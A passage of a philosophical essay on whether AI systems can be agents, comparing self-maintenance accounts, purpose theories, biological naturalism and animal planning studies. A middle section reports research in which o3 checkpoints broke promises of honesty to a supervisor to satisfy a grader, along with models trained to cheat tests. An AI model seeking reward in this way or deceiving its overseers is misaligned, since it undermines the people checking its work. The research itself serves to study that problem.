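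The same equation can describe the battery of a robot vacuum cleaner. But when the battery reaches 0, the machine just stops, and it works again as soon as someone plugs it in. An empty battery is bad because the owner wants a clean floor. If the owner moves out and no longer cares, it is hard to say why an empty battery would be bad.

### Three conditions

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this line of thought into a definition of agency. Symons and Abumusab used a much less strict version of it to argue that chatbots are minimal agents.

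- Individuality: the system separates itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together, whereas people decide for their own convenience where a traffic jam begins and ends.
- Asymmetry: the system is a source of activity in its surroundings, as in the relaxed version.
- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by a norm that comes from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A hiccup starts in a living body, but there is nothing that it would be for a hiccup to succeed.

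The last condition needs the word "regulates" because if persistence alone were enough, a candle flame would be an agent. The flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but unlike a hungry shrew, it cannot do anything different when its fuel runs low.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | yes | yes | yes |
| Candle flame | arguably | no | no |
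| Robot vacuum cleaner | no, a factory built it | yes | no, its makers chose the norm |
| Language-model agent | no, its work does not produce its program or its computers | partly, since someone has to start it | no, developers and users supply the norm |

These verdicts hardly depend on how capable a system is. A language-model agent could become a hundred times more capable and still fail the individuality condition, because its answers would do nothing to keep its computers running. On functionalist accounts like Dung's or Chai and Railton's, by contrast, better planning and learning make a system more of an agent.

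### Jaeger's case that AI only mimics agency

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) draws the strongest conclusion from self-maintenance. It argues that no program can be an agent, even one that controls a robot, and that people should stop using the term "AI agent".

He bases agency on "autopoiesis", the way organisms manufacture themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. The proteins work only if they fold and fit together properly, which requires suitable conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling which nutrients, salts and wastes cross its membrane, using proteins it has made. Each process therefore depends on the others. The cell's primary goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep these processes going.

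According to Jaeger, none of this requires thought, and a bacterium that swims toward food is already a natural agent. He adds that even the simplest organisms need predictive models, but he uses "model" so broadly that a model need not represent anything. His view conflicts with the representational one because it counts creatures that may have no representations as agents and excludes machines that plan with a detailed map.

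Jaeger grants that programs can have purposes and can sometimes choose between tasks without human intervention, but he says they always do this on behalf of a person or an organisation. Training on vast amounts of data can hide this because nobody writes the goal down explicitly, though someone still chose the data, the objective and the computers.

However, a system can act on someone's behalf and still be an agent. A horse that pulls a plough does so for a farmer and has no interest in the furrow. It is an agent because it has other purposes, such as avoiding the whip and getting back to its hay. So Jaeger's point has to be that a program has no purposes beyond the ones people gave it. The fact that a program serves somebody isn't evidence that it lacks other purposes.

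Jaeger describes two further differences between organisms and programs. One is that engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that the same program runs on many machines, whereas in an organism the two are inseparable. This helps explain why a program has so little at stake, since it can survive the destruction of any computer that runs it. But the separation doesn't by itself show that a program has no goals. If doctors could copy a woman's memories and plans into a new body, she would still want to finish the novel she was writing.

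The other difference is that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and where they first have to work out what their problems are. A program, in Jaeger's view, lives in a small world of well-defined data, and so cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations or use common sense. This part of his case now looks weak, because language-model agents take vague requests, work out what the user probably meant, and look for missing information. Jaeger can answer that they only mimic understanding, but in 2023 he also predicted that programs would be unable to do certain things. If no performance could count against that claim, it is true by definition and no longer a prediction.

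### Whether self-maintenance explains goals

The phrase "self-made" can refer to a system's past or to how it works now. Suppose chemists built an exact copy of a living mouse, molecule by molecule. The copy would not have made itself and would have no parents. But it would have to eat to live, so it would be an agent from the start under the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. This is a strength of their account. Butlin's suggestion that goals require a history of learning or selection cannot so easily accommodate the copy.

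Knowing that a goal originated in someone else's plans doesn't settle whose goal it is. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd because they wanted sheep in pens. But a young collie will try to herd ducks or children even when no farmer is present and no one wants it to, and most people would say that the collie wants to do this. If human purposes can shape a dog's goals without making them any less the dog's, then the fact that people gave a machine its goals doesn't show that the machine has none of its own. The difference between the dog and the machine has to lie in what they are like now.

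Defenders of the argument can say that the dog, like the horse and the shrew, has to keep itself alive. But the need to stay alive explains relatively few of the things animals try to do. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes two cases that show this, although the paper is arguing against the theory that all behaviour serves to reduce surprise.

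A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a burrow, ambushing whatever walks past. He could stay there safely for years, but no female will come to him, so he has to risk his survival by leaving to mate. Corals are an even starker case. Some release eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to cues in their surroundings. Fertilisation can follow if a coral does this at the same time as its neighbours, but otherwise its effort is wasted. The coral never registers whether it got the timing right, and the outcome makes no difference to its own survival.

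Both animals can behave well or badly, but by the standard of reproduction, not self-maintenance. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception, which biologists can usually explain by the benefit to offspring and other relatives. But the exceptions would include every animal that takes a risk to breed, and there are very many of those. Some defenders of the view reply that parents and offspring together form a larger system that maintains itself across generations. But then the lineage has something at stake, and the view was supposed to explain why things matter to the individual. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar complaint about surprise. If one moves the prediction from the individual coral to the whole population, he says, "prediction" becomes a metaphor and the theory no longer constrains what any individual does.

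Human goals are even further from survival. A man who spends his evenings on a chess problem is not trying to stay alive, and a hunger striker is risking death for a cause. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and others have extended their account to cover such cases by arguing that habits also maintain themselves. Each evening at the chessboard makes the next one more likely, so the habit has conditions for its own continuation, much as a body does. But if a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough for agency, the argument is less effective against machines, because a program that learns from its own past output could have such a pattern too.

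Self-maintenance therefore explains well why anything is good or bad for an organism at all, but not what the organism is trying to do at a given moment. To learn that the shrew is after a beetle and not a mate, one has to watch how it behaves when something gets in its way, or find out what its inner states represent, just as one would with a robot.

### Machines that maintain themselves

None of the three conditions requires carbon, cells or DNA, so a machine could in principle meet them. Suppose the bakery's programs had to pay for their own computing out of the shop's takings, and hired mechanics to mend the ovens and engineers to replace worn-out servers. If they missed their payments, the computing firm would delete them and the business would cease to exist. The bakery would have to sell bread to keep existing, and a foolish lease would be bad for it even if nobody owned it or cared.

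The bakery's reliance on people for all its repairs need not rule out agency, since a dairy cow is an agent and relies on a farmer for food, shelter and medicine. Buying parts instead of making them need not rule it out either. Animals also take in ready-made parts, including amino acids that their bodies need and cannot produce. Still, a mouse turns its food into new tissue by chemical processes that run throughout its body, and the bakery does nothing so thorough. It seems the bakery would meet the conditions to some degree, and more fully than any vacuum cleaner.

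*Desire homuncularism*, which develops a late idea of Dennett's, reaches a similar conclusion about minds in general. It allows that a mind may require the kind of caring that living systems have, which builds up from many small parts. But it defines this caring by its function, so a machine could in principle have it.

Some scientists suspect that no engineering description could capture what matters for agency. Frank (2026), in *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, uses a distinction by the neurobiologist Francisco Varela, who helped develop the idea of autopoiesis. Varela contrasted a logic of control, in which one looks at a system from outside and asks what its parts are and how they interact, with a logic of autonomy, which suits systems that create and maintain themselves. The distinction is a useful reminder to ask what a system's activity does for the system. But self-maintenance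 can also be described from outside, as in Jaeger's account of how a cell makes its proteins and how the proteins keep the cell going.

Haseltine (2026) claims in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is already alive by any working definition that draws on biology. This is hard to accept if living things must maintain themselves, because technicians and power companies keep data centres running, and giving a bad answer does not harm a model. His claim does show that "alive" is no clearer than "agent". If people disagree about whether software is alive, requiring agents to be alive does little to settle whether software can be an agent until someone specifies which feature of living things agency requires.

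### Purposes of one's own

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, tries to identify that feature without restricting it to organisms. The piece summarises his paper "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026. Unlike Jaeger, he counts AI systems as agents. He says they have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which only have effects. But he holds that present AI systems get their purposes from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own.

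His explanation is that purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", in a way that has no counterpart in today's AI. His book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) described one form this synergy can take. A squirrel gets nuts in many different circumstances, by whatever route is open. It does this because nuts kept it alive, helped its ancestors to breed, and rewarded the tricks it has learned. Getting nuts in the past therefore helps explain why the squirrel is still alive and still getting them, without anyone having to want it to have them.

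An account along these lines can handle the cases that are a problem for accounts based on self-maintenance. The coral releases its eggs at the right moment because ancestors that did so left descendants, so reproduction is among its purposes even though the coral gains nothing. The condition also isn't "organocentric", to use Shea's word, because it depends on whether a system's success at reaching an outcome helps to explain why the system exists and behaves as it does. In his view, only living things now meet the condition, but machines could come to meet it, and he sees tiny hints of this already.

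Shea concludes that people can choose either to develop AI systems as ever more powerful tools or to let them move toward having purposes of their own. On Jaeger's view, people have no such choice, because nothing they do with software could produce an agent. Having purposes of one's own is also different from having coherent goals, which Shea requires of an agent.

Not every biologist would agree that organisms have purposes. Svensson (2026) argues against using either concept in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*. If organisms have no purposes, the contrast between their purposes and those of machines disappears. But even if evolution has no purpose and biologists can explain it without the idea, they may still need to say that a squirrel is looking for the nuts it buried last autumn. Shea and Jaeger both regard such purposes as ordinary products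 of natural processes.

### Sub-goals and unintended goals

In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane takes a stricter view than Shea. He argues that having a mental state is a kind of task, because perceiving or thinking involves trying to pick something out, and that only a system with its own goals can have tasks. A book's words refer to things, but the book isn't trying to refer to anything. AI agents have no goals of their own either, he says, because people set the aims that ultimately drive them.

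Cochrane acknowledges that AI agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who gave the system its task. He compares them to running past a defender in football, which makes sense only as a step toward scoring, just as scoring makes sense only as part of playing football. He says living beings can have goals of their own because their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep them alive.

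The football analogy holds for sub-goals. Voyager, for example, set itself goals in Minecraft, each of which was a way of following its developers' instruction to discover as many different things as it could. But the analogy does not show that a person must set the highest goal. Cochrane treats that as a fact about how AI systems work, and training can go wrong in a way that makes it doubtful.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a research summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right and ignore the coin, which no one had wanted it to do.

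Developers often train a language model with a grader, an automated process that scores its output. The research concerns the more worrying possibility that the model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, instead of what the developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching.

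Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then put both copies in a situation where the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

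They did not simply state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what it thought the testers hoped to see. Their measure of reward-seeking was the difference that the belief made:

shift = P(breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing) − P(breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty)

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

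| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More reinforcement learning had apparently made the model far more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. Another possible explanation is that later versions were more easily swayed by documents of any kind. To check this, the researchers also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as which of two ways to write a loop. Over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader on average. The results changed comparatively little when the documents gave the conflicting preferences of two parties other than the grader.

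In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader was 33 percentage points. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward, it was 86.

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. The coin program need not meet this definition, because it could run to the right without any notion of reward. The late version of o3 very probably does meet it, because the researchers changed its behaviour by changing what it believed. This is the same kind of evidence as editing a vacuum cleaner's map and watching it head for a doorway that isn't there. It supports the claim that inner representations guide such models' choices, at least in the settings the researchers tested.

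The result is also a problem for Cochrane. The late version broke its promise when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, so it was pursuing a goal that its developers had not set in any ordinary sense. Cochrane could reply that the developers built the grader and chose to train with it. They did, but setting up a process that produces a goal is different from choosing the goal. Parents who choose a child's school shape what she comes to want, but she may still want things they never chose.

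The model's goal may not have been its own, even if its developers did not intend it. If a clerk setting a thermostat mistypes 12 as 21, the thermostat will hold the room at a temperature nobody wanted, but no one would say that it has a purpose of its own. An unintended goal may be just an imposed goal that someone specified incorrectly. Shea can therefore accept that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and still deny that they have purposes of their own.

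The experiment cannot settle the matter, because the researchers were measuring something else. They point out that their measure does not distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks the grader's approval to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. The distinction matters for whether a goal is the system's own, since a goal that a system protected from its trainers would look much less like a tool's purpose. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as something a model may show in one kind of task but not another.

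Reinforcement learning raises a harder question for Shea than the thermostat does. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so the model seeks reward now partly because seeking it succeeded before. That sounds rather like the squirrel, which repeats the tricks that got it nuts. But nuts reward the squirrel because its body needs food, whereas a high score doesn't feed or repair the model and counts as a reward only because developers decided that it would. Still, developers choose which versions to keep and build on partly by such scores, so success at getting them can affect which models exist next year. This process is more like breeding sheepdogs than setting a thermostat. Unlike the model, though, a collie has a body whose needs were there before anyone began to breed it. Jaeger, Shea and their critics disagree about whether that is the difference that matters.

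### Biological naturalism

A separate argument leads from agency to life through consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of biological naturalism on which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He rejects the common assumption that performing the right computations is enough for experience.

Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes Seth's reasoning. In his view, emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive correspond closely to predictions the brain makes to regulate the body. The processes behind those predictions are deeply rooted in the way living bodies continually regenerate themselves, and Seth doubts that they are simply computation. When a woman's blood sugar falls, for example, her brain has to anticipate the shortage and correct it, and hunger would be how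 this regulation feels.

Even sympathetic readers dispute parts of Seth's biological naturalism. Godfrey-Smith welcomes the view but thinks Seth gives prediction too large a role. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers it indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, yet observes that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to the unexpected abilities of very simple systems, and doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Seth himself is open to consciousness in AI systems that differ from today's and are "in some relevant sense alive", according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*.

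Suppose Seth is right about experience. To get from there to a conclusion about agency, one needs a further premise.

1. Only living things have experience.
2. Only things with experience are agents.
3. So only living things are agents.

Biological naturalism ties consciousness to life, so it counts against artificial agents only if agents also need experience. Nobody has yet argued for that requirement in a way that people who reject phenomenal intentionality must accept. Without it, a machine that plans a route and avoids obstacles could be an agent that feels nothing, even if consciousness requires life. Jaeger could not use this argument, since he counts bacteria as agents and says that natural agency needs no cognition. His case against artificial agents and Seth's case against conscious AI are independent of each other.

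Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi defended a similar position about AI in *Nature* in 2026. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, reports their conclusion that AI in silicon is unlikely to become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. They distinguish consciousness sharply from intelligence, which they define broadly as "doing, or performing functions". Fleming, who studies consciousness and self-knowledge, objects that this leaves no room for evidence of consciousness, because anything a scientist could measure in a machine would count as more intelligence, however closely it resembled what accompanies consciousness in people.

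Their distinction applies to agency because choosing actions, pursuing goals and planning are all functions in this broad sense. If a machine can perform all such functions without being conscious, it can meet every functional account of agency without consciousness. Someone who accepts the distinction can therefore strongly doubt that machines have feelings and still have no reason to doubt that they can act.

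Fleming and Shea make a different objection in a commentary on Seth's article. Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on details of how living bodies work. Fleming and Shea reply that goal-directed planning and imagination might equally depend on overlooked biological details. They argue that whether any of these abilities needs biology is an empirical question, and that it is arbitrary to raise the possibility only for consciousness. Fleming adds that even if scientists did find such a detail, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon.

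Nobody should settle the matter in advance, but scientists can check planning in a way that they cannot check experience. Engineers have built model-based reinforcement learners that plan and whose every step they can inspect, so planning of that kind does not depend on biology. AI agents now also carry out long tasks that require them to revise their plans when something fails. People and other animals may plan in some further way that does need living tissue. If so, researchers could look for problems that animals solve and machines cannot.

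Fleming also suggests that biology may matter for moral status. He thinks that moral status might rest on the frailty of living things and their constant need to keep themselves alive, rather than on consciousness, as people usually assume. If so, the shrew's precarious energy supply would be a reason to care what happens to it, but the robot's lack of such frailty would not make it less of an agent.

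## Whether agency depends on a particular kind of brain

If planning depends on some biological detail, the layout of the brain is an obvious place to look for it. The animals people most readily credit with plans, such as dogs, monkeys and humans, are mammals, whose brains have a cortex, an outer sheet of neurons arranged in layers. But mammals all inherited the cortex from the same ancestor, so the fact that they share it is weak evidence that agents need one.

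### How much one more species proves

Suppose a zoologist is undecided between two hypotheses: that agency requires a layered cortex, and that mammals have one only because they inherited it. She decides that otters are agents and finds that they have a layered cortex. This was certain under the first hypothesis and almost certain under the second, since otters are mammals. If its probability under the second was 0.99, then by the rule applied to the patient squeezing a nurse's hand, the finding multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Fifty species of mammal would raise the odds from 1 to only about 1.65. If she wrongly treated the fifty as separate tests, each with an even chance of having a cortex under the second hypothesis, she would get odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1, which is more than a thousand million million to 1.

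She can learn much more from a bird, because birds have no layered cortex of the mammalian kind. If she finds a bird that seems clearly to be an agent, the first hypothesis, that the cortex is necessary, can be true only if she has misjudged the bird's behaviour or its brain. If that finding has a probability of 0.05 on the first hypothesis and 0.8 on the second, it lowers the odds on the first by a factor of 16. Even after fifty mammals, the odds are now about ten to one against the cortex being necessary.

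The 0.05 figure is the one worth arguing about, because someone who suspects that the bird only looked as if it was planning will want a higher one. The details of the experiments therefore matter. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, can also be evidence for a requirement. If birds had independently evolved a layered cortex, that would have been a good reason to think agents need one.

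### Ravens and crows

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. Corvids (the crow family) and parrots have brains that weigh 1 to 25 grams, yet their cognitive abilities are on a par with those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. The *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) describes a bird's forebrain as having neurons grouped in dense clusters instead of layers. However, *Conscious birds* (2025) reports that researchers have found layers and columns in birds too, but only in the areas that process the senses.

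Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens. Each bird in the tool condition first learned to get food out of a box with a stone. The next day, the experimenters showed the bird the box but gave it no stone, then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the bird chose. In a second condition, the useful object was a token that the bird could exchange with a person for food. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so success would be hard to explain by an instinct for hiding food.

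The ravens chose the stone and later used it in about 79% of trials. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked it 25% of the time. With a delay of 17 hours, the figure was 89%. When the tray also held food they could eat at once, they still took the stone in 74% of trials. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens make decisions about a future they cannot see.

But the birds knew before the test that the stone led to food, and nothing else on the tray ever had. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) simulated the experiment with a program that learns only by association. The program gives each action and each thing it perceives a value, and adjusts these values by a rule much like the Q-learner's. Some of the food's value passes to the sight of the box, and from there to picking up the stone, as the chest's value passed back to the door in the two-room game.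 Suppose that picking up the stone has risen to 2.5 while each useless object is still worth 0. The program gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its value, and chooses among the options in proportion to their weights. On a simple setting, the stone gets a weight of e^2.5, or about 12.2, and each useless object gets 1, so the program takes the stone 80% of the time.

Those figures are only an illustration, but Lind's full simulation reproduced the main patterns in the raven study and in an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos. Lind finds it paradoxical that AI researchers credit this kind of learning for programs that beat people at chess and Go, while many animal researchers dismiss it as too simple to explain what ravens do.

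The ravens chose the useful object every time when the reward was nearer in time and place. Kabadayi and Osvath take this as evidence that the birds were considering the delay. However, the birds took that test last, after dozens of trials, so practice may explain their perfect score.

A stricter test offers the animal several objects that have all earned it food. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then used only the tube to teach the birds a sequence in which a crow saw an apparatus, chose an object five minutes later, and reached the apparatus ten minutes after that. In the test, the crows saw the platform on some trials and the dispenser on others. A crow that chose the object with the best record of earning food would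 have taken the stick, which was now useless. Only four of the nine crows reached the test. Three of them chose correctly in nine, seven and seven trials out of ten, and the fourth in three. Guessing among the five objects would give two correct choices in ten on average.

A crow could produce even this result without thinking about the future. The birds had learned to drop stones on the platform, so remembering the platform may have brought the stone to mind. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is an unlikely explanation but cannot completely rule it out. As a test, they suggest letting a crow watch somebody remove or destroy the apparatus. A crow that is planning should then lose interest in the stone.

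The most impressive evidence comes from problems with several stages. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, hid the stages from one another behind a wooden screen. A crow with a stick had to remember which compartment held a stone, pull the stone out with the stick, and carry it to another compartment to release some meat. The remaining compartment held a second stick, which was no help. Eight of the eleven crows that began with this problem eventually reached 16 correct choices in 20, four of them with no more than five errors. In the second year, the crows had to decide before setting out, because the researchers also counted it as a mistake if a crow picked up its tool and went to look in a compartment first.

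A harder version included trials in which the crow already had a stone and could take it straight to the meat, ignoring the tools in the other compartments. Four of eight crows mastered this version, one of them only after 69 trials. A crow called Saturn failed it despite having scored 20 out of 20 on the first problem.

Gruber and colleagues regard their results as conclusive evidence that some crows plan several moves ahead. The crows needed a lot of practice, though, making about 31 errors on average in one stage of training, and did much worse when they had to start with a stone instead of a stick. They may have learned more of the routine through practice than the word "plan" suggests. But a crow that fetches one tool to get another, and skips that step when it is unnecessary, is choosing actions for their consequences. That is all Butlin requires of a minimal agent, and Lind's program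 would also qualify. On Butlin's account, the dispute over planning is therefore about how sophisticated crows are as agents, not whether they are agents.

Ravens, crows and jays are close relatives, so they count as one independent case rather than three. Not every corvid succeeds, either. Scrub jays hid food where they expected to get no breakfast, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) notes that this result did not replicate in Canada jays.

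Birds and mammals are not entirely independent cases either. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes how vertebrates with very differently shaped forebrains have kept many of the same types of nerve cell. The crows are therefore strong evidence that planning does not need a layered cortex, but they don't show that planning is possible without those cell types.

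### Octopuses and bumblebees

The octopus is a far more distant relative, whose ancestors separated from ours well over 500 million years ago, before fish existed. Figà-Talamanca, in the paper that uses the severed arm to argue against Floridi and Sanders, reports that octopuses can open jars, use tools and navigate complex surroundings, and that they seem to recognise individual people. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and control of its actions is divided between brain and arms in an unusual way. A command from the brain reaches several arms, but only one carries it out. The brain apparently never receives information about the arms' position, but it does store what they have learned about objects by touch and taste.

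An octopus that opens a jar to get at a crab shows some flexibility, because it has to reach a familiar goal by an unfamiliar route, but it may not need much insight. An inquisitive animal with eight strong arms could loosen a lid by accident and repeat whatever worked, though it would still be learning from the consequences of its actions. The octopus's anatomy is evidence against the idea that an agent must control its movements in detail from one place, but not against the need for a central brain, since the octopus has one.

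Bumblebees have a central brain, but it is tiny. Researchers have taught them to pull a string to bring an artificial flower within reach, and to roll a ball to a marked spot for sugar water. Bees don't encounter flowers on strings in the wild, so the complete string-pulling routine is very unlikely to be innate. Rewards can lead bees to learn actions that are new to them. But they could learn either task in small rewarded steps, or by using cues from other bees, without understanding, for example, how the string moves the flower.

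Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, report that a honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons. A mouse has 68 million and a human 86 billion. The nucleus accumbens, part of the human reward system, is larger than the bee's whole brain, but a few widely branching neurons do a similar job in the bee. Larger brains are probably more precise and robust, and can store more, but bees can learn a new action because of its results without billions of neurons. This learning doesn't establish whether a bee enjoys a sugar reward. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review research on emotion, prediction and attention in insects, and grant that it doesn't yet make it certain that insects are conscious.

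### Box jellyfish

A box jellyfish has no central brain. *Setting the Pace* explains that it has an integrating centre in each quarter of its body, and that a ring nerve and a diffuse nerve net connect the four. Each centre has six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. As late as 2021, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* concluded from the available studies that jellyfish and their relatives did not learn by association.

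The fingernail-sized Caribbean box jellyfish hunts among mangrove roots that can damage its body. It judges a root's distance by how dark the root looks against the water, so in murky water a nearby root can seem distant. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes how Jan Bielecki and his colleagues put 12 of the animals in a round tank with faint grey stripes on its wall. Over about seven minutes, the jellyfish went from bumping into the wall 1.8 times a minute to 0.78, and their average distance from it grew from 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres.

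The researchers also put jellyfish in a tank with plain grey walls, where the animals kept bumping into the walls, according to Freethink's *Jellyfish surprise scientists by learning without a brain*. The jellyfish in the striped tank were therefore probably not just tiring or getting used to captivity. The team then cut off some of the eye clusters and showed them moving bars on a screen, with a weak electric pulse in place of a collision. Within five minutes, the clusters responded to pale bars they had previously ignored by sending the signals that normally make a jellyfish dart away.

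Bielecki and his colleagues call this operant conditioning, or learning from the results of one's own behaviour. The term fits the swimming jellyfish better than the severed eyes. According to Freethink, a pulse came whenever a bar appeared, whatever the eyes did, so the eyes were learning that one event goes with another, much as a dog learns that a bell means food. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs wants more animals tested before he accepts that jellyfish learn, because the study tested only 12 and they varied a good deal.

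If jellyfish do learn, they may be learning very little. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes how the bell pulses faster when an obstacle appears and contracts later on the side facing it, which turns the animal away. A few collisions might lower the contrast needed to trigger this response. The jellyfish would then behave more safely because of its past collisions, which is one ingredient of agency, without representing the obstacles or wanting to avoid them. The permissive view can count it as a modest agent on that basis, but those who think agents need representations have no reason yet to agree.

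### Insect brains and the vertebrate midbrain

Brains that are built differently may still perform the same functions, and Klein and Barron argue that insect and vertebrate brains do. They compare the whole insect brain with the vertebrate midbrain and some neighbouring structures, which lie beneath the cortex and are much older than it.

| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among the things around it | superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain | central complex |
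| Registering hunger and other bodily needs | hypothalamus and nearby clusters | small groups of specialised neurons |
| Learning which things matter | parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | mushroom bodies |
| Settling which action to take | basal ganglia | protocerebrum |

The first job is hard because when an animal turns its head, the image of its surroundings sweeps across its eyes, and it has to avoid mistaking its own movement for movement in the world. An animal with several senses can correct for its own movement more efficiently by doing so once, in a single model of itself and its surroundings, than separately for each sense. The animal's needs then give weight to different parts of the model. For instance, a patch of clover matters more to a hungry bee than to one that has just fed. Possible actions compete, and the winner controls the body, so no further controller has to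 inspect the model and decide.

Klein and Barron infer that insects probably have subjective experience, because they accept the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's view that this kind of modelling makes such experience possible in humans. Paul and Mendl (2016) reply that people with blindsight can grasp objects accurately and avoid obstacles without being able to report seeing them, so such processing can occur without experience. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) also reject the inference. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, they argue that a nervous system can have experience only if it models its own processing, which requires a specialised architecture.

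These objections leave the comparison intact as an account of how animals choose what to do. It is weaker as evidence about agency because its evolutionary history is uncertain. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth have argued that the central complex in insects and the basal ganglia in vertebrates descend from the same structure in a remote common ancestor. If so, the two systems may be similar only because both were inherited from that ancestor. If they evolved separately, their similarity suggests that mobile animals with many needs have few good ways to choose between actions. Klein and Barron say it is unclear which is right.

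Klein and Barron do not extend experience to every animal with a nervous system. They exclude the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has a centralised nervous system and can learn, because it cannot tell where things are in relation to itself. A hungry worm moves more and searches at random, whereas a hungry bee returns to where it found food before. They also exclude box jellyfish, whose sense organs steer different parts of the body independently, and, as far as they knew in 2016, all artefacts.

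Yet Klein and Barron's criterion is how a system is organised, and they say the number of neurons matters only if it affects that organisation. A mapping vacuum cleaner does a crude version of some of the jobs in the table. It has to allow for its own movement to build a map, and it weighs a low battery against an unfinished floor. Klein and Barron can say that its model is much too poor for experience. But if choosing actions well depends on doing these jobs, a machine doesn't have to copy either kind of brain to do them.

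### What the animals still share

Crows, octopuses, bees and jellyfish differ in most of their brain anatomy, but all have neurons and bodies, and all seem to learn from experience. All except the jellyfish also have a central place where competing drives meet. Any of these features might be what agency requires.

Animal agents all have neurons, but this is weak evidence that agency requires them, because the animals probably inherited them from a common ancestor. Agency more plausibly requires a body, since an agent must have some way of affecting its surroundings. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Klein and Barron quote, argued that moving about also favours general intelligence. A tree faces the same few problems repeatedly and can specialise in them, while a roaming animal meets many different problems, each less often, and does better with general methods. But this argument depends on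 the variety of problems, not on physical movement, so it would apply equally to a program that handled both tax returns and travel bookings.

Learning may have evolved more than once. Nagayasu Nakanishi, an evolutionary biologist quoted by Science News, suggests checking this by comparing the cellular machinery that jellyfish and other animals use to learn. If the mechanisms are very similar, the animals probably inherited the ability, and if they are very different, it probably evolved separately. Separate origins would suggest that animals in a changing world badly need to learn. But an agent need not be learning all the time, since the chess program is an agent and does not learn.

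Choosing between competing drives looks more like a real requirement, because the reason for it does not depend on ancestry. A shrew cannot hunt and sleep at once, and Shea's cleaning robot, whose priorities changed every minute, achieved neither of its goals. Any system that has several goals and can do only one thing at a time needs some fairly stable way to choose between them. The choice does not have to be made in one place, since a jellyfish has four centres and still swims in one direction.

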